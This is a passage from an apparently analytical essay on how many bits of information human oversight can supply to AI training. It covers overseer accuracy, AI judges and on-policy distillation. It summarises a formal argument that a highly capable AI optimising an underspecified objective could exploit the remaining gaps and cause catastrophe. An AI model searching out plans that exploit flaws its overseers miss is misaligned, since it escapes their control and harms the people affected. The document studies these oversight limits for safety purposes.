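One person could supply the first two, and a workforce of Mercor's size could supply the third in one to ten weeks, before any reduction for shared errors. Later training made the programs much shorter. A pretrained model with 7 billion parameters needed 25 million bits to reach its best score on instructions, but after the developers' full training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of that drop may have occurred because the later training included data for the same tasks.

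These lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist, but they leave out the feedback needed to find the program. In the experiment with 13 numbers, the final update took up 208 bits, while training used up to 90,000 bits of feedback, at most one for each of four attempts at 7,500 problems over three passes. Overseers who don't know the right program in advance have to supply the feedback for this search. A computer can check the answers to these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about qualities that only people can judge.

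### The bits that are hardest to supply

If a model has learned most of what people think from text, the bits it still lacks are likely to concern cases that text omits or gets wrong, and that people judge badly. An overseer who checks difficult answers with 55% accuracy supplies 0.007 bits per answer. At 10 minutes a check, supplying 40 bits would take at least 920 hours, compared with under three hours for chat comparisons. More hours of checking won't be enough if most people miss the same flaw.

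Xing argues that choosing better questions (active selection) isn't enough on its own because it doesn't make people more attentive, so helping them notice a hidden flaw is more useful than asking about it again.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a very capable AI might need more bits than anyone could provide. In their model, a designer sends a message about their goals, the AI builds an objective from it, and the AI then finds the plan that scores highest. A message of k bits can carry at most k bits about the goals. To keep the result above a safety threshold, the objective must contain at least

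D/a

bits about the designer's true goals. Here D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome, and a is the highest probability, across all outcomes, that a capable AI could bring a given outcome about. Dividing by a matters because the AI may be unable to reach any particular safe outcome. The objective has to rank enough of them correctly for at least one to be available.

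For example, suppose outcomes score between 0 and 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an AI pursuing an arbitrary goal scores 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, which one overseer would take about 150 years to supply through chat comparisons. If a is one in a billion, it needs 4 billion bits, which would take a workforce the size of Mercor's at least 15 years.

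The number of bits training needs depends on how far the AI can generalise. The basic proof assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is plainly untrue of human preferences. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that *a* stays tiny even then, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems less convincing for broad groups, because an outcome in which the AI stops and asks for permission is nearly always available. If people can identify the group of such outcomes as safe, then by the formula training needs only a few bits.

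The bits in the formula can come from pretraining text as well as from overseers. At 3 bits a token, that text contains about 3 × 10¹³ bits, though most have nothing to do with human goals. The proof is therefore compatible with the reply that models already know a lot about human judgement, but it shows how much harm any remaining gaps could do once an AI searches hard for plans that exploit them. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities can make an objective with few bits useful. A common way to limit them is to penalise a model for straying far from its pretrained behaviour.

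### Written principles and AI-generated labels

Developers can get more use out of scarce human bits by having an AI apply them. Suppose they train an AI judge on 10,000 human labels, each carrying 0.189 bits, and the judge then labels a million pairs. The new labels take up a million bits of storage, but the data processing inequality means they can't contain more information about the target than the judge had. The judge had at most 1,890 bits from the human labels, plus whatever it learned in pretraining. The new labels are still useful because they show the model in training how the same standard applies to a million different cases.

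The rule doesn't apply to a judge that also runs programs or looks up documents, because it gets new information from the world.

Overseers can supply bits efficiently by writing principles. An overseer might write that an honest "I'm not sure" is better than an invented fact. If that is one of 1,000 equally plausible principles, choosing it supplies 10 bits in perhaps a minute. Supplying the same 10 bits through comparisons with 75% accuracy would take at least 53 labels, or 40 minutes. The AI judge can apply the principle to any number of answers, using its existing knowledge of what "invented" means.

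A principle can contain information that its author's labels lack. Someone who is misled by confident errors in most comparisons may still know, on reflection, that accuracy matters more than confidence. But if the judge misunderstands the principle or can't recognise an invented fact, it will repeat the same error in every label, and generating more labels won't reveal it.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If these figures are treated as accuracies, the grader gives 0.075 bits about an expert's choice and a second expert gives 0.13. The grader therefore supplies more than half as much information as a second expert, without the hour that expert would spend reading. But this information is about the experts' choices, including their mistakes.

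AI feedback can also be much denser than a single verdict on each answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that RL teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, whether a person or another model grades it. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. A 10,000-token answer receives 10,000 scores instead of one. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used the method to replicate a recipe from the Qwen3 models with a fraction of the compute RL requires. The scores reflect the teacher's tendencies, including any errors it has learned about what people want.

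Lambert says many teams new to this kind of training now skip human preference data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Besides comparisons, developers mainly pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. An hour of human judgement is likely to yield the fewest bits on tasks at that limit, but those bits are also the least likely to be ones the model already has.
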